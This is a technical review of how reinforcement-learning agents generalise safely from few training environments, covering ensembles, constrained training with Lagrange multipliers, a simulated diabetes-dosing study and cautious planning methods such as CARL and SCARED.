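Real environments have structure, and engineers often know some of it. For example, they may know the equations for how a robot moves but not the values of a few parameters, such as friction or mass. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, use this knowledge to train for a range of parameter values while collecting data at only one of them. They accept that generalising from a few settings is impossible without structure, and they assume smoothness, meaning that a small change in a parameter such as friction causes a small, predictable change in what each action does.

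Their method edits the agent's recorded experience. A record contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state $s'$. If $c_0$ is the friction in training and $c$ is a different friction, the method replaces the next state with

$$s' + \frac{\partial f}{\partial c}\,(c - c_0),$$

where $f$ is the rule that gives the next state, and the derivative says how fast the outcome changes with friction. It adjusts the reward in the same way. The agent then trains on these edited records as if it had been driving on many surfaces.

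Chapman and colleagues prove that, for a given policy, the resulting error in the action-values grows at most with the square of $c - c_0$, so halving the distance from the training value cuts the limit on the error to a quarter. Suppose a car needs 20 metres to stop on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.8. At 0.7 it needs 22.9 metres, and the straight-line estimate is 22.5. At 0.4 it needs 40 metres, but the estimate is only 30. The method can therefore replace a number of training surfaces near the original one, but it can't replace training on an icy road if the agent has trained only on a dry one.

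The proof relies on demanding assumptions. The agent has to observe the friction directly, and the derivatives have to be available at every step. Rewards must also change smoothly, whereas stepping into lava changes the reward abruptly from 0 to −1. Near such an edge, a small error in where the agent stops can cause a catastrophe. The theorem also covers only agents that discount the future heavily. If a small difference in the state neither grows nor shrinks from one step to the next, and the policy is equally sensitive to it, the discount factor must be below one half. The driving and CoinRun experiments used 0.99 or more. However, Chapman and colleagues also report that in simulations the method generalises comparably to training on randomly varied parameters, so it may work far beyond the cases they can prove.

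Earlier theory also relied on smoothness, but needed samples from many settings. According to Chapman and colleagues, Modi and colleagues (2018) covered the range of settings with training points and treated each new setting like its nearest neighbour. This takes many training points when several parameters vary. Ten values each of friction, mass, wind and slope make 10,000 combinations. If an error of 0.01 is acceptable and the error grows in proportion to the distance, each parameter may need 100 values, or 100 million combinations for all four, but ten values each are enough if the error grows with the square of the distance. Chapman and colleagues also cite Malik and colleagues (2021) for lower bounds on how many settings an agent has to sample even when neighbouring settings behave alike, so smoothness reduces the number but can't always make it small.

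Designers can also build structure into the network. *Teaching a Machine to Read Maps with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gave an agent a map of each maze and a network designed to work out where on the map it was. After training on 100 mazes, the agent found more than 90% of the targets in mazes larger than any it had trained on. The largest of these had about three times as much open space as the largest training mazes. This result isn't directly comparable to the one for random mazes, which took 64,000 levels, because those agents had no map. But it shows that 100 environments can be enough when the designer builds in an ability the agent would otherwise have to learn. The agent did need a considerable number of steps to locate itself.

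The 2025 work mainly shifts the question from how many environments to add, as in the older curves, to how to use what the designer knows about them. If the designer knows how the environments differ, putting that knowledge into the training data or the network may take much less effort than building another 10,000 levels.

### Number and diversity

A training set can be large without being varied. In one Procgen experiment, agents always played the levels in the same order and went back to the first level whenever they failed. In principle they could reach any number of levels, but they rarely got past the twentieth. In most games they became competent at the first several levels, but when the order became random at test time, they turned out to have learned almost nothing about the game in general. Generalization depends on how many different levels an agent practises on, which may be far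 fewer than the generator can produce.

Li and colleagues also tested their agents on real traffic scenes, which they rebuilt in the simulator from recordings by Waymo, a company that develops self-driving cars. Training on more computer-generated scenes made the agents better at new generated scenes but not at the real ones. Li and colleagues then kept the number of training scenes at 100 and varied only how many of them were real. The higher the share of real scenes, the more often the agents succeeded on real test scenes.

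Variety seems to matter for demonstrations as well. Andres and colleagues gave their agents recorded episodes to imitate, and varied the quality of the recordings and the number of levels they came from. In two Procgen games, the diversity of the recordings mattered more than their quality.

For rare dangers, a designer can do much better than random sampling. If one room in a thousand is icy, a random set needs about 10,000 rooms to include ten icy ones. A designer who knows about the ice can build ten icy rooms and add them to a set of 1,000. But the training rooms are then no longer random draws from the distribution the agent will face, so the PAC-Bayes guarantee doesn't apply. A separate test set of randomly drawn rooms solves this problem, and the benefit of training on ice justifies the extra rooms.

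None of the agents in these experiments was a language model. Language models learn about many dangers from text before they are trained by reinforcement in a limited set of tool-use environments, such as simulated inboxes and file systems, so environment counts from mazes and platform games may not carry over to them. An equivalent experiment would vary the number of tool-use environments in training and count harmful actions, such as deleting a user's files, in held-out ones. The search behind the figures above did not cover work on such agents, so someone may already have run this experiment.

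## Averaging several agents

A designer who can't get more training rooms can still train more agents on the rooms available and combine them into a group called an ensemble. Kenton and colleagues trained nine DQN agents on each set of gridworld rooms. The agents differed only in their random starting weights and in the random moves they made while exploring. In a new room, all nine networks receive the same picture, and a fixed rule combines their outputs into one move.

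An ensemble can help if its members make different mistakes. A network's estimate for a case that training did not cover depends partly on its initial weights, so nine networks may produce nine quite different estimates.

### Means and votes

Suppose an agent in an unseen room stands next to lava, where the true value of stepping in is −1. Eight of the nine networks estimate this value at −0.8, and the ninth at +0.9. On its own, the ninth would probably walk in. The mean of the nine estimates is

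$$\bar{Q} = \frac{8 \times (-0.8) + 0.9}{9} \approx -0.61.$$

The ensemble takes the action with the highest mean estimate. If the mean for stepping into the lava is −0.61, the ensemble avoids the lava as long as any other move has a higher mean. But if five networks estimate +0.9 for the lava move and four estimate −0.8, the mean is +0.14. The ensemble may then step into the lava, even though four of its networks valued the move about correctly.

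To see when averaging works, split each network's error into a part $b$ that all the networks share and an individual part $e_i$, where the individual parts are independent and have standard deviation $\sigma$. The error of the mean is

$$b + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i,$$

and its random part has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. Nine networks therefore cut the individual errors to a third but leave the shared error as it was. Individual errors with a standard deviation of 1 would send a single DQN agent into the lava about once in 100 choices, as calculated earlier, and averaging nine networks would almost eliminate such mistakes. If all nine fail to detect the lava and value it like bare floor, averaging does nothing.

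A majority vote has the same limitation. Suppose each of nine networks has to choose between the lava and one safe move, and each independently chooses the lava 10% of the time. A majority will choose the lava only about once in 1,100 choices. If instead all nine choose the lava in the same tenth of the rooms and the safe move in the rest, the vote fails 10% of the time, just as each network does. In a room where each network independently has a 60% chance of choosing the lava, voting even raises the chance to 73%. Predicting how much an ensemble would help therefore requires knowing whether the agents fail in the same rooms, as well as how often each one fails.

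The mean and the vote can lead to different moves. Suppose all nine networks value a safe move at 0.4, five value the lava at 0.5, and four value it at −0.9. The lava wins the vote by five to four, but its mean value is only −0.12, so the mean favors the safe move. This is a reason to prefer the mean where catastrophes matter, since a minority of very low estimates can rule out a move. However, one enormous overestimate can also outweigh eight sensible estimates in the mean, though this should be rare in the gridworld, where all true values lie between −1 and 1.

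PPO agents draw their actions at random from a set of probabilities, so Kenton and colleagues had to combine them differently in CoinRun. A PPO network gives each action a score, called a logit, and the action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. In one version of the ensemble, they averaged the logits of five agents and drew an action from the resulting probabilities. In the other, each agent drew an action and the ensemble played the most common one.

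### Results in the gridworld and CoinRun

In the gridworld, the ensemble that averaged action-values had fewer catastrophes in new rooms than plain DQN, even with very few training rooms. In their workshop paper, Kenton and colleagues describe the catastrophes as "significantly reduced (but not eliminated)". Plain DQN had catastrophes in at most roughly one test room in ten, so the reduction can't have been much more than ten percentage points.

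In CoinRun, neither kind of ensemble solved significantly more levels or had significantly fewer catastrophes than a single PPO agent, though there was a slight improvement with 10 training levels.

The CoinRun comparison could easily have missed a modest effect. Each ensemble used all five agents, so there was only one ensemble of each kind for each number of training levels, and no way to tell how much the result would vary with five new agents. The gridworld result has the same limitation if its nine agents also formed a single ensemble, although a reduction at several training-set sizes is harder to attribute to chance.

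Kenton and colleagues also tried dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of a network during training so that it can't depend too heavily on any of them. In the gridworld they dropped units with a probability of 20%. They list dropout among the changes that reduced catastrophes, though they say only that most of their methods beat plain DQN. In CoinRun they tried switching dropout off after training, so that it only reduced overfitting, and leaving it on, so that repeated passes through one network gave slightly different outputs, like an ensemble with only one network to train. Both did worse than PPO without dropout.

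This is weak evidence against dropout, because they trained only one dropout agent for each number of levels. They also lowered the dropout probability from 10% to 1% during training. If they used the final value at test time, the repeated passes would have differed very little, so averaging them would have had almost no effect.

### Why averaging helped in only one of the tasks

Kenton and colleagues suspect that averaging did not work because of the delay between a jump and the lava. Delay would have this effect only if it caused most of the agents to misjudge the same jumps. If four of five agents recognised a bad jump, the ensemble could reject it just as it rejects a step into lava. Shared misjudgements are plausible, since judging a jump requires experience of similar gaps, and all five agents had practised on the same few levels.

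The network architecture may also have made the agents' errors more alike in CoinRun. In the gridworld, the fully connected network's response to lava in an unfamiliar position depended heavily on its starting weights, and averaging removes errors of that kind. The convolutional network used in CoinRun should make fewer of these errors, so a larger share of its errors may come from the training levels.

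Another difference is that the gridworld ensemble always took the action with the highest mean, whereas the CoinRun agents sampled theirs from a probability distribution. Suppose four agents give a fatal jump a probability of 1% and the fifth gives it 99%. Averaging the logits lowers the probability to about 6%, but an agent that spends 20 steps at the edge still has a 71% chance of jumping at least once. Logits also show only how strongly an agent favors one action over another, so they don't measure how bad an action is. Lava and timeouts carried equal penalties, which gave the agents little reason to wait.

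The ensemble's smaller size explains little of the lack of improvement. Averaging five networks instead of nine still cuts independent errors to 45% of their size in a single network, which should have produced a visible improvement if those errors had caused most of the deaths. Shared errors therefore seem the most likely explanation, perhaps made worse by the random draws. Kenton and colleagues could have checked this with their existing test episodes by counting how many of the five agents died in each level when acting alone.

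### Ensembles that explore

Later researchers have mostly used ensembles to estimate an agent's uncertainty. The three studies below report return or the number of levels solved, but not the number of catastrophes.

Jiang and colleagues used an ensemble during training. Their agent, EDE, has one network with five copies of its final layers, called heads, which have different starting weights and are trained on different batches. When the heads disagree about an action's value, the agent probably has too little experience of that action. EDE adds a bonus for this disagreement to the action's estimated value, much as the agent in Jiang and colleagues' five-by-five grid did for moves it had rarely tried. This is a sensible way to treat a doubtful step near lava in a simulator, because the agent can find out what happens by trying it. Each head predicts a range of possible returns, which lets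 the method separate uncertainty due to lack of experience from ordinary variation in outcomes. The agent did significantly worse when it used both to guide exploration.

Across the 16 Procgen games, EDE reached almost three times the median score of the same learning method without the ensemble. In CoinRun, however, it scored 6.7 on new levels, compared with 8.6 for PPO. It scored only 6.6 on its training levels, so it had difficulty learning the game rather than generalising to new levels.

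*Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) introduced ExpGen, which trains ten agents to maximize reward and one to visit as many different states as possible. In a new level, ExpGen follows the ten agents' choice of action when enough of them agree. Otherwise the exploring agent takes over for a short, random number of steps, in the hope of reaching a state where enough of the ten agree again.

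The exploring agent generalises well. With 200 training mazes, its own score was 1.7% lower on new mazes than on training mazes, while an ordinary agent's reward was 38.8% lower. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that exploration is harder to memorise than a single route to a reward.

They also compared ExpGen with LEEP, an earlier ensemble method by Ghosh and colleagues. LEEP trains each member on a separate subset of the levels, which should make their errors less alike but gives each member fewer levels to learn from. It also encourages the members to agree, and acts roughly at random when they don't. The table also includes EDE and IDAAC, the latter of which trains a single agent and separates policy learning from value learning. All the agents trained on 200 levels for 25 million steps. Reaching the coin or the cheese earns 10, so a score of 8.6 means the agent solved 86% of the levels.

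| Method | CoinRun, training levels | CoinRun, new levels | Maze, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, single agent | 9.4 | 8.6 | 5.6 |
| LEEP | 6.7 | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| EDE | 6.6 | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| ExpGen with PPO agents | 9.8 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| IDAAC, single agent | 9.8 | 9.4 | 5.6 |
| ExpGen with IDAAC agents | 9.1 | 9.3 | 7.8 |

In Maze, ExpGen raised the share of new levels solved from 56% to 83%. Most of the gain came from the exploring agent. When Zisselman and colleagues replaced its moves with random ones, the share fell to 62%, not far above that of a single PPO agent.

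The CoinRun scores are consistent with the 2019 result, since ten PPO agents barely outperformed one. Zisselman and colleagues set the required level of agreement separately for each game, and in CoinRun it was one agent out of ten. A single agent always agrees with itself, so the exploring agent should never have taken over. Meanwhile, a better way of training a single agent cut failures on new levels from 14% to 6%.

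Exploring when unsure is risky if the level contains something deadly. Suppose an agent solves 80% of new levels and times out in the rest. If exploration then leads it to the goal in another 12% of levels and into lava in 3%, its solved rate rises to 92%, but its catastrophe rate rises from zero to 3%. Maze has no lava, so scores on it don't measure this risk. Zisselman and colleagues acknowledge the danger and suggest that a second ensemble could identify unsafe actions, but they did not test this.

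The exploring agent has some reason to be careful, because an episode that ends early leaves it fewer states to visit. It therefore learns to avoid every kind of ending, including reaching the goal. In a lava room, it would have an incentive to stay out of the lava, and unlike the agents trained for reward, it would gain nothing by hurrying past. It is an open question whether this caution would carry over to new rooms as well as the agent's exploration does, but this would be easy to test in the 2019 gridworld.

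### Copies of one trained agent

Training ten agents from scratch takes a lot of compute. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) instead trained one agent, the teacher. They then distilled it by training new networks to reproduce its choices in states recorded in the training environments. The ensemble averages these networks' outputs.

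They prove a limit on how far such an ensemble can fall short of the best possible return in new environments. It has the form

$$J^{*} - J \le A\left(\kappa B + \frac{D}{\sqrt{N}}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of copies, $\kappa$ measures how poorly the training environments cover the variation in the new ones, and $A$, $B$ and $D$ are constants that depend on the task and the network. More copies shrink only the second term. The first is the counterpart of the shared error: it stays the same however many copies there are, and only broader training data reduces it.

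The proof assumes infinitely wide networks and rewards that change smoothly from state to state, whereas lava makes rewards change abruptly. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore also ran experiments, including one in which a robot arm had to reach a target and the environments differed in the direction from which the arm approached. The agents trained on four directions, 90 degrees apart, and were tested on every direction. Averaged over 20 repetitions, the test return was 0.78 for a single copy, 0.86 for ten copies and 0.98 for a hundred, compared with 1.17 in training.

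In Four Rooms, the gridworld with doorways, the teacher had a test return of 0.74. With one of the three sets of recorded states, a single copy reached 0.72 and ten copies reached 0.84. Copies also did better when the recordings included more varied states from the same training levels.

Neither task contains anything dangerous, and distillation could lose information that matters for safety. A copy of a good policy learns that the teacher doesn't step into the lava, but not that doing so is far worse than wasting a move, because the teacher's action probabilities don't include this information. Copying a DQN agent's action-values would preserve it.

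### The cost of an ensemble

Training nine DQN agents takes nine times as many episodes as training one, or nine million for each set of gridworld rooms. ExpGen trains eleven agents for 25 million steps each, a total of 275 million. Much of that may be unnecessary, since in Maze an ensemble of four scored 8.0 and an ensemble of ten scored 8.2. EDE takes only about 2.5 times as long per training step as the same method without an ensemble, because its heads share most of the network. With three heads it takes about 1.7 times as long and performs comparably. Distillation uses the least simulator time. In Four Rooms, the ensemble needed only about 12% more steps than the teacher's eight million. A deployed ensemble of separate networks also has to run all of them at every step, which is trivial for small gridworld networks but could matter for large networks on a robot that has to react quickly.

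None of these methods needs a new environment, so they suit cases where computing power is plentiful and environments are scarce. But adding a few well-chosen environments can help more than adding many networks. In the robot-arm task, a single network trained on eight directions had a test return of 1.11, higher than that of a hundred networks trained on four.

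## Training with an explicit safety constraint

In the lava gridworld, Kenton and colleagues set the penalty for lava at 1. A larger penalty would have made the agents more cautious, but it is hard to know in advance what size of penalty leads to an acceptable number of catastrophes. Constrained training lets the designer choose the acceptable number instead. The task becomes a constrained MDP, with a reward $r_t$ and a cost $c_t$ at step $t$:

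$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d,$$

where $d$ is the cost limit.

### How the multiplier works

The usual method subtracts the cost from the reward with an adjustable weight $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier. If $J_R$ is the expected reward and $J_C$ the expected cost, the agent maximises

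$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

After each batch of episodes, the algorithm adjusts the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_C - d)\big)$$

Here $\hat{J}_C$ is the average cost in the batch and $\eta$ is a step size. The multiplier rises when the cost exceeds the limit and falls when the cost is below it.

Suppose that reaching the goal in a lava room earns 1, stepping into lava earns 0 and has a cost of 1, and the limit on average cost is 0.01. The multiplier is 2 and $\eta$ is 5. If 5% of the episodes in a batch end in lava, the average cost is 0.04 over the limit, so the multiplier rises to 2.2. In its next update, the agent treats lava as a loss of 2.2. If no episode in the next batch ends in lava, the multiplier falls to 2.15.

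The multiplier determines how much risk is worth taking. A route that ends in lava with probability $p$ and otherwise reaches the goal is worth $1 - p - \lambda p$, which is better than standing still only if $p$ is below $1/(1+\lambda)$. This threshold is one half when the multiplier is 1, as in the original gridworld, and 1% when it is 99. At any given moment, then, a constrained agent is an ordinary agent with a penalty of $\lambda$ in its reward, and differs only in how the size of that penalty is set.

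This causes a problem when there are few training rooms. An agent that has mastered all of them rarely touches lava, so its cost stays below the limit and the multiplier falls. If the multiplier reaches zero, lava is no worse than a timeout. The agent still avoids lava in the training rooms because it is rewarded for reaching the goal, but it gains nothing by stopping when it is unsure. Random exploration counteracts this because the agent still touches lava occasionally, which adds some cost. But a small training set makes the constraint easy to satisfy, so the constraint has little influence on what the agent learns.

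### What the constraint guarantees

If training succeeds, the average cost over the training distribution is at most $d$. With a limit of 0.01 and 1,000 equally common training rooms, an agent could walk into the lava every time in ten of the rooms and still meet the constraint. The constraint does not cover rooms outside the training distribution. Training can also fail to satisfy it within the distribution, as it did for the constrained driving agents in MetaDrive, whose costs were still above the limit when training ended.

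The limit also applies only to the cost as the designer defined it, which may differ from the harm people care about. This matters in the most thorough test of whether constrained training carries over to new environments.

### One training patient, nine new ones

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained agents to manage diabetes in simulated patients. Every five minutes, the agent receives 14 numbers, including a noisy glucose reading, the amount of insulin still active from recent doses and the time until the next meal. It then recommends a dose of insulin and an amount of carbohydrate. It cannot observe how sensitive the patient is to insulin or how quickly the patient absorbs it, so a new patient changes the hidden dynamics, as a new floor with unknown friction would. A dose can also cause harm long after it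 is given, because the insulin keeps working.

The simulator itself blocks insulin when the glucose reading is below 70 mg/dL and enforces an hour between doses, so the agents in all the results below already had some protection.

Kwon and colleagues tested eight constrained algorithms. Five use a multiplier: PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian, RCPO, FOCOPS and CUP. CPO and PCPO restrict or correct each policy update to keep the cost within the limit, and CRPO alternates between raising the reward and lowering the cost.

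The nine cohorts covered children, adolescents and adults, each with type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes with an insulin pump, or type 2 without one. In each cohort, every algorithm trained on a single patient for five million steps, or about 17,000 simulated days. The trained agents then treated the other nine patients in the cohort without further learning. Kwon and colleagues repeated the training three times.

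The paper argues that training on one patient prevents the agent from memorising varied physiologies and forces it to learn general dynamics. The opposite seems more likely, because an agent that has treated only one patient has no reason to learn which of that patient's features are unusual.

They report two main outcomes. Time in range is the percentage of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The risk index is the average over time of

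$$r = 10\,f(G)^2, \qquad f(G) = 1.509\,\big((\ln G)^{1.084} - 5.381\big),$$

where $G$ is the glucose level. The risk is zero at about 112 mg/dL and about 7.7 at either end of the target range. It reaches about 22 at both 50 and 250, so a fall of 20 below the range counts as much as a rise of 70 above it.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patients | Time in range, unseen patients | Risk index, training patients | Risk index, unseen patients |
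|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Seven of the algorithms lost between 8 and 13 points of time in range between training patients and unseen patients. With PPO-Lagrangian, an unseen patient spent about six hours a day outside the range, compared with three and a half for a training patient. PCPO has almost no gap because it failed on the training patients too. The other seven performed so similarly on unseen patients, with standard deviations of up to 4.9 points across training runs, that the table is not a good basis for choosing among them for new patients.

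Training episodes lasted one day, while the tests on unseen patients lasted seven. The scores for training patients probably also cover seven days, because Kwon and colleagues say in their appendix that they also report performance on training patients over that period. However, that statement accompanies a different set of plots. If the scores came from one-day episodes instead, part of the drop could be due to the longer test.

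The size of the drop is less certain than the table suggests. Separate results for each type of diabetes imply that PPO-Lagrangian averaged about 78% on unseen patients, not 75%. More importantly, the training patient may be easier to treat than the other nine, in which case even an agent trained on all ten would do worse on the nine. Training a separate agent on each of the other nine patients would show how well an agent can do on them, and so how much of the drop is a failure to generalise.

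Among type 1 patients, low-glucose events were more frequent under PPO-Lagrangian than high-glucose events (13.3% versus 2.0%). Low glucose is also the more acute danger. An agent would be expected to cause too much of it by giving doses suited to one patient to others who are more sensitive to insulin. However, without the same breakdown for the training patient, it is unclear how much of this problem already existed with that patient.

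The results also don't show directly that the agents broke their constraint. The cost limit was 100 per episode. If it applies to the plain sum of costs over a day, a patient could spend the whole day at 64 or 225 mg/dL, with zero time in range, and the agent would still comply. The table reports clinical outcomes, which matter more than the cost, but it omits how often the cost exceeded 100 on unseen patients. It also omits a catastrophe rate, such as the share of patients who had a severe low.

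The study is good evidence that safe behaviour learned on one patient gets worse on others, whichever constrained algorithm produced it. It can't show how quickly more training patients would help, because there was only one. Rather than add more, Kwon and colleagues filter the agents' recommendations at deployment.

### Learning caution from varied environments

An agent that has trained on many versions of a task can learn how much they differ, and so how uncertain it should be about the next one. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020), by a different group from the one that built the 2018 mazes, develops this idea into a method called CARL. Its agent learns a model of its surroundings and uses the model to plan.

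In one task, a car has to turn right at a corner without touching the edge of the road. The car's width changes between training episodes, and the agent isn't told what it is. Five neural networks learn to predict where the car will go and whether it will touch the edge. Because the width is hidden, their predictions have to allow for a range of outcomes.

To choose a move in a new environment, the agent considers hundreds of possible action sequences, predicts the result of each over 25 steps, and carries out the first action of the best one. It then plans again from wherever it ends up. CARL has two ways of making these choices cautious:

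- **CARL (Reward)** scores a plan by the worse half of its predicted returns and ignores the better half.
- **CARL (State)** predicts catastrophes separately. The score of a plan $A$ is

$$R(A) - \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{H} \frac{n_i}{N},$$

where $R(A)$ is the average predicted reward, $H$ is the number of steps, $N$ is the number of networks, and $n_i$ is the number that give a catastrophe at step $i$ a probability above one half. The multiplier here is fixed and enormous. One network's warning costs a plan 10,000 points, while completing the turn earns a bonus of only 100. A single warning from five networks can therefore rule out a plan, whereas a majority vote would ignore it.

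The training sets were small. The agent trained on about 100 car widths, about 50 pole lengths in a task where it had to balance a pole on a cart, and about 100 ball sizes in a task where a robot hand had to rotate two balls in its palm without dropping them. These numbers can be enough because only one quantity varies between environments, so 50 random values cover the range quite densely. In the fourth task, a running robot had one disabled joint, so only a handful of bodies were possible.

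Many of the test environments lay outside the training range. The widest test car was twice as wide as any in training, and the longest pole was about three times as long. The agents could also keep learning for ten episodes, or fifteen longer rounds in the hand task, so these are not zero-shot tests. The published catastrophe counts appear only as curves, but the direction of the results is clear:

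- With the widest car, every other method hit the edge of the road in nearly every episode. CARL (State) did so much less often and was the only method that completed the turn.
- With poles at least 1.5 long, nearly every method had a catastrophe in every episode. CARL (State) only delayed it.
- In the hand task, CARL (State) dropped the balls less often than the same planner without caution, at all six ball sizes.
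- The running robot, tested with a front foot disabled, had the fewest catastrophes with CARL (State), which also earned the highest reward.

The result for the car is impressive because no car in training was wide enough to hit the edge from as far away as the test car could. The agent drove more slowly and took a wider turn, which left enough margin for the wider car. Caution doesn't help in the same way with the long pole, because it may be hard to leave a margin.

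More caution wasn't always safer. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the threshold for a warning from one half to one quarter, the car often avoided a familiar danger by not turning, but then sometimes hit other edges of the road, which it had not encountered in training.

### Learning within a cost budget

CARL retrains its networks as it gathers experience, which may be impractical on a deployed robot. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) introduced SCARED, an agent whose weights stay fixed after training. Its transformer, the kind of network used in language models, receives a record of everything the agent has done in the current environment, including earlier episodes and their costs. An agent that hit an obstacle in its first episode can therefore avoid that place in its second.

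The agent also receives a cost budget $\delta$ for each episode. An ordinary constraint on the average would let a very costly first episode pass if later ones were cheap. To prevent this, SCARED maximises

$$\sum_{k} G_k - \lambda \sum_{k} \max(0,\, C_k - \delta),$$

where $G_k$ and $C_k$ are the expected reward and cost of episode $k$. The multiplier then changes in proportion to the largest value of $C_k - \delta$. Suppose the budget is 5 and three successive episodes cost 8, 4 and 3. The average is exactly 5, so an ordinary multiplier would stay where it was. SCARED's multiplier rises, because the first episode exceeded the budget by 3, and only that episode incurs a penalty. This is sensible, since the first episode in a new environment is when the agent knows least.

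Moeini and colleagues prove that if this procedure converges, the resulting policy earns the highest reward possible within the budget, but they don't prove that it converges. Their result applies to the environments that training averages over. Whether the agent stays within budget in other environments is an empirical question.

The agents faced two kinds of new environment. In the easier kind, simulated robots had to run at target speeds that were missing from training but lay between speeds that were included, so the agent could succeed by interpolating. The harder kind changed the layout. In a nine-by-nine grid with 25 obstacles, the goal and the obstacles tended to be near the centre in training and near the edge in testing. The agent could see only its own position, so it had to discover the obstacles by stepping on them, at a cost of 1 each time. A continuous version used two simulated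 robots.

The probability of an obstacle in a cell was proportional to $e^{-\alpha x}$ in training and $e^{\alpha x}$ in testing, where $x$ is the distance from the centre. Moeini and colleagues prove that the two distributions separate completely as $\alpha$ grows without limit. The experiments used $\alpha = 0.5$. If $x$ is straight-line distance, a corner was about 17 times less likely than the centre to be chosen for an obstacle in training and 17 times more likely in testing. That is a large shift, but training layouts would still include some obstacles far from the centre.

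In both kinds of test, SCARED's reward rose and its cost fell as it completed more episodes in a new environment. Moeini and colleagues report that nearly all episodes stayed within the budget, although they show the costs only as curves. An agent that learned by imitating records of another safe algorithm's training did fairly well in the grid, but its costs did not fall in the continuous version, and they rose with one of the running robots.

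The training program kept drawing new layouts, so the results don't show how SCARED would do with only ten or 100. The results also depend on penalties that the agent can incur more than once. When it steps on an obstacle in the grid, it loses a point and remembers the location. If the obstacle were lava, stepping on it would end the episode, so the agent would learn about the lava through the catastrophe it was supposed to avoid.

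### When some environments can't be made safe

A designer who wants safety in every environment could train the agent for the worst environment instead of the average. This fails if the agent can't avoid a catastrophe in the worst one. Suppose a car needs 20 metres to stop on a dry road and 40 on a slippery one, and an obstacle appears 30 metres ahead. On the slippery road, the car will crash even if it brakes perfectly. An agent judged only by its worst result gets the same result whether or not it brakes, so it may never learn to brake on roads where braking would work.

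*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the largest set of environments in which one policy can always stay safe. Each environment has parameters that the agent can observe, such as the grip of the road and the starting speed, but nobody knows in advance which combinations are survivable.

Feasibility-Guided Exploration treats a single safe run as proof that safety is possible with those parameters, because the simulator has no randomness. It doesn't treat a crash as proof that safety is impossible, since a better policy might have survived. The method keeps a list of every parameter combination that the agent has ever survived, and trains a classifier on a mixture of this list and the agent's latest runs. Suppose 90% of the examples come from the list, and a combination is equally common in both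 sources. If the agent once survived that combination but now always crashes, the classifier should still give it a score of 0.9, while a combination that no policy can survive gets zero.

The agent then trains on three kinds of environment:

1. Ordinary samples from the whole range of parameters.
2. Environments that the classifier considers survivable but in which the current policy does badly.
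3. Environments that the classifier does not yet consider survivable, in case the agent can now manage them.

In a driving task, the agent sometimes had to overtake through a narrow gap to stay safe, but starting conditions that required this were extremely rare. The method devoted far more training to them than a competing method did, and its agent got through the gap while the competing method's agent crashed. In a task with a hopping robot, the method eventually devoted a third of its samples to a gap between two platforms. Several methods that choose environments by regret concentrated much less on that gap, which So and colleagues attribute largely to errors in estimating regret.

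The method had the highest safety rate across the tasks. According to So and colleagues, it also achieved over 50% more coverage of difficult conditions than the best existing method. The safety rate includes only environments in which at least one of the tested methods stayed safe. It therefore excludes environments where every method crashed but a better policy could have survived, so the rates may be too high in absolute terms.

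The tests measure how well an agent covers a range of environments that it could train on freely. A designer with 50 recorded environments and no simulator couldn't generate more examples of the rare overtaking problem. The tasks also have no goal apart from safety, so the results don't show how much usefulness an agent would lose by being safer. With random dynamics, one safe run could be luck, so the list of survivable environments would be unreliable.

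### A separate cost or a penalty in the reward

At any point in training, a constrained agent is equivalent to one with a penalty of $\lambda$ in its reward, so a separate cost can improve transfer only indirectly. The multiplier $\lambda$ may reach a better penalty than a designer would have guessed, or a network that predicts only danger may generalise better than one that predicts both reward and danger.

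None of these four papers isolates either effect. Kwon and colleagues did not test ordinary PPO or an agent with a fixed penalty, and their reward already includes a prediction of the patient's risk. Moeini and colleagues tested a method with a penalty, which did badly, but that method adapts by changing its weights and doesn't use a record of earlier episodes. In the tasks of So and colleagues, safety is the only objective, so it can't be separated from another reward. Li and colleagues tested both a penalty and a constraint in their driving experiments, and with few training scenes both led to high costs on new maps.

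The two versions of CARL come closest to a useful comparison. With the running robot, CARL (State) earned a reward of about 1,400, while CARL (Reward) earned about 750 and had more catastrophes. But the two versions differ in how they use their predictions as well as in what they predict. CARL (Reward) discards the better half of the predicted outcomes, which may be a poor rule regardless of what is being predicted.

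The hand task is more informative, because its reward already includes a large penalty for dropping a ball. The planner without caution still dropped the balls more often than CARL (State), which also predicted catastrophes separately. This is some evidence that a separate signal helps. However, CARL (State) subtracted 10,000 points for each warning, so the benefit may have come from the size of the penalty. An ordinary planner with an equally large penalty in its reward might have done as well.

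Keeping the cost separate from the reward lets an operator make SCARED more cautious in a dangerous place by giving it a smaller budget, without retraining. When Moeini and colleagues varied the budget, SCARED's highest episode costs followed it closely, while those of the other methods did not. An agent with a fixed penalty in its reward cannot be adjusted this way unless it has trained with a range of penalties and can observe which one applies.

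## Blocking dangerous actions at deployment

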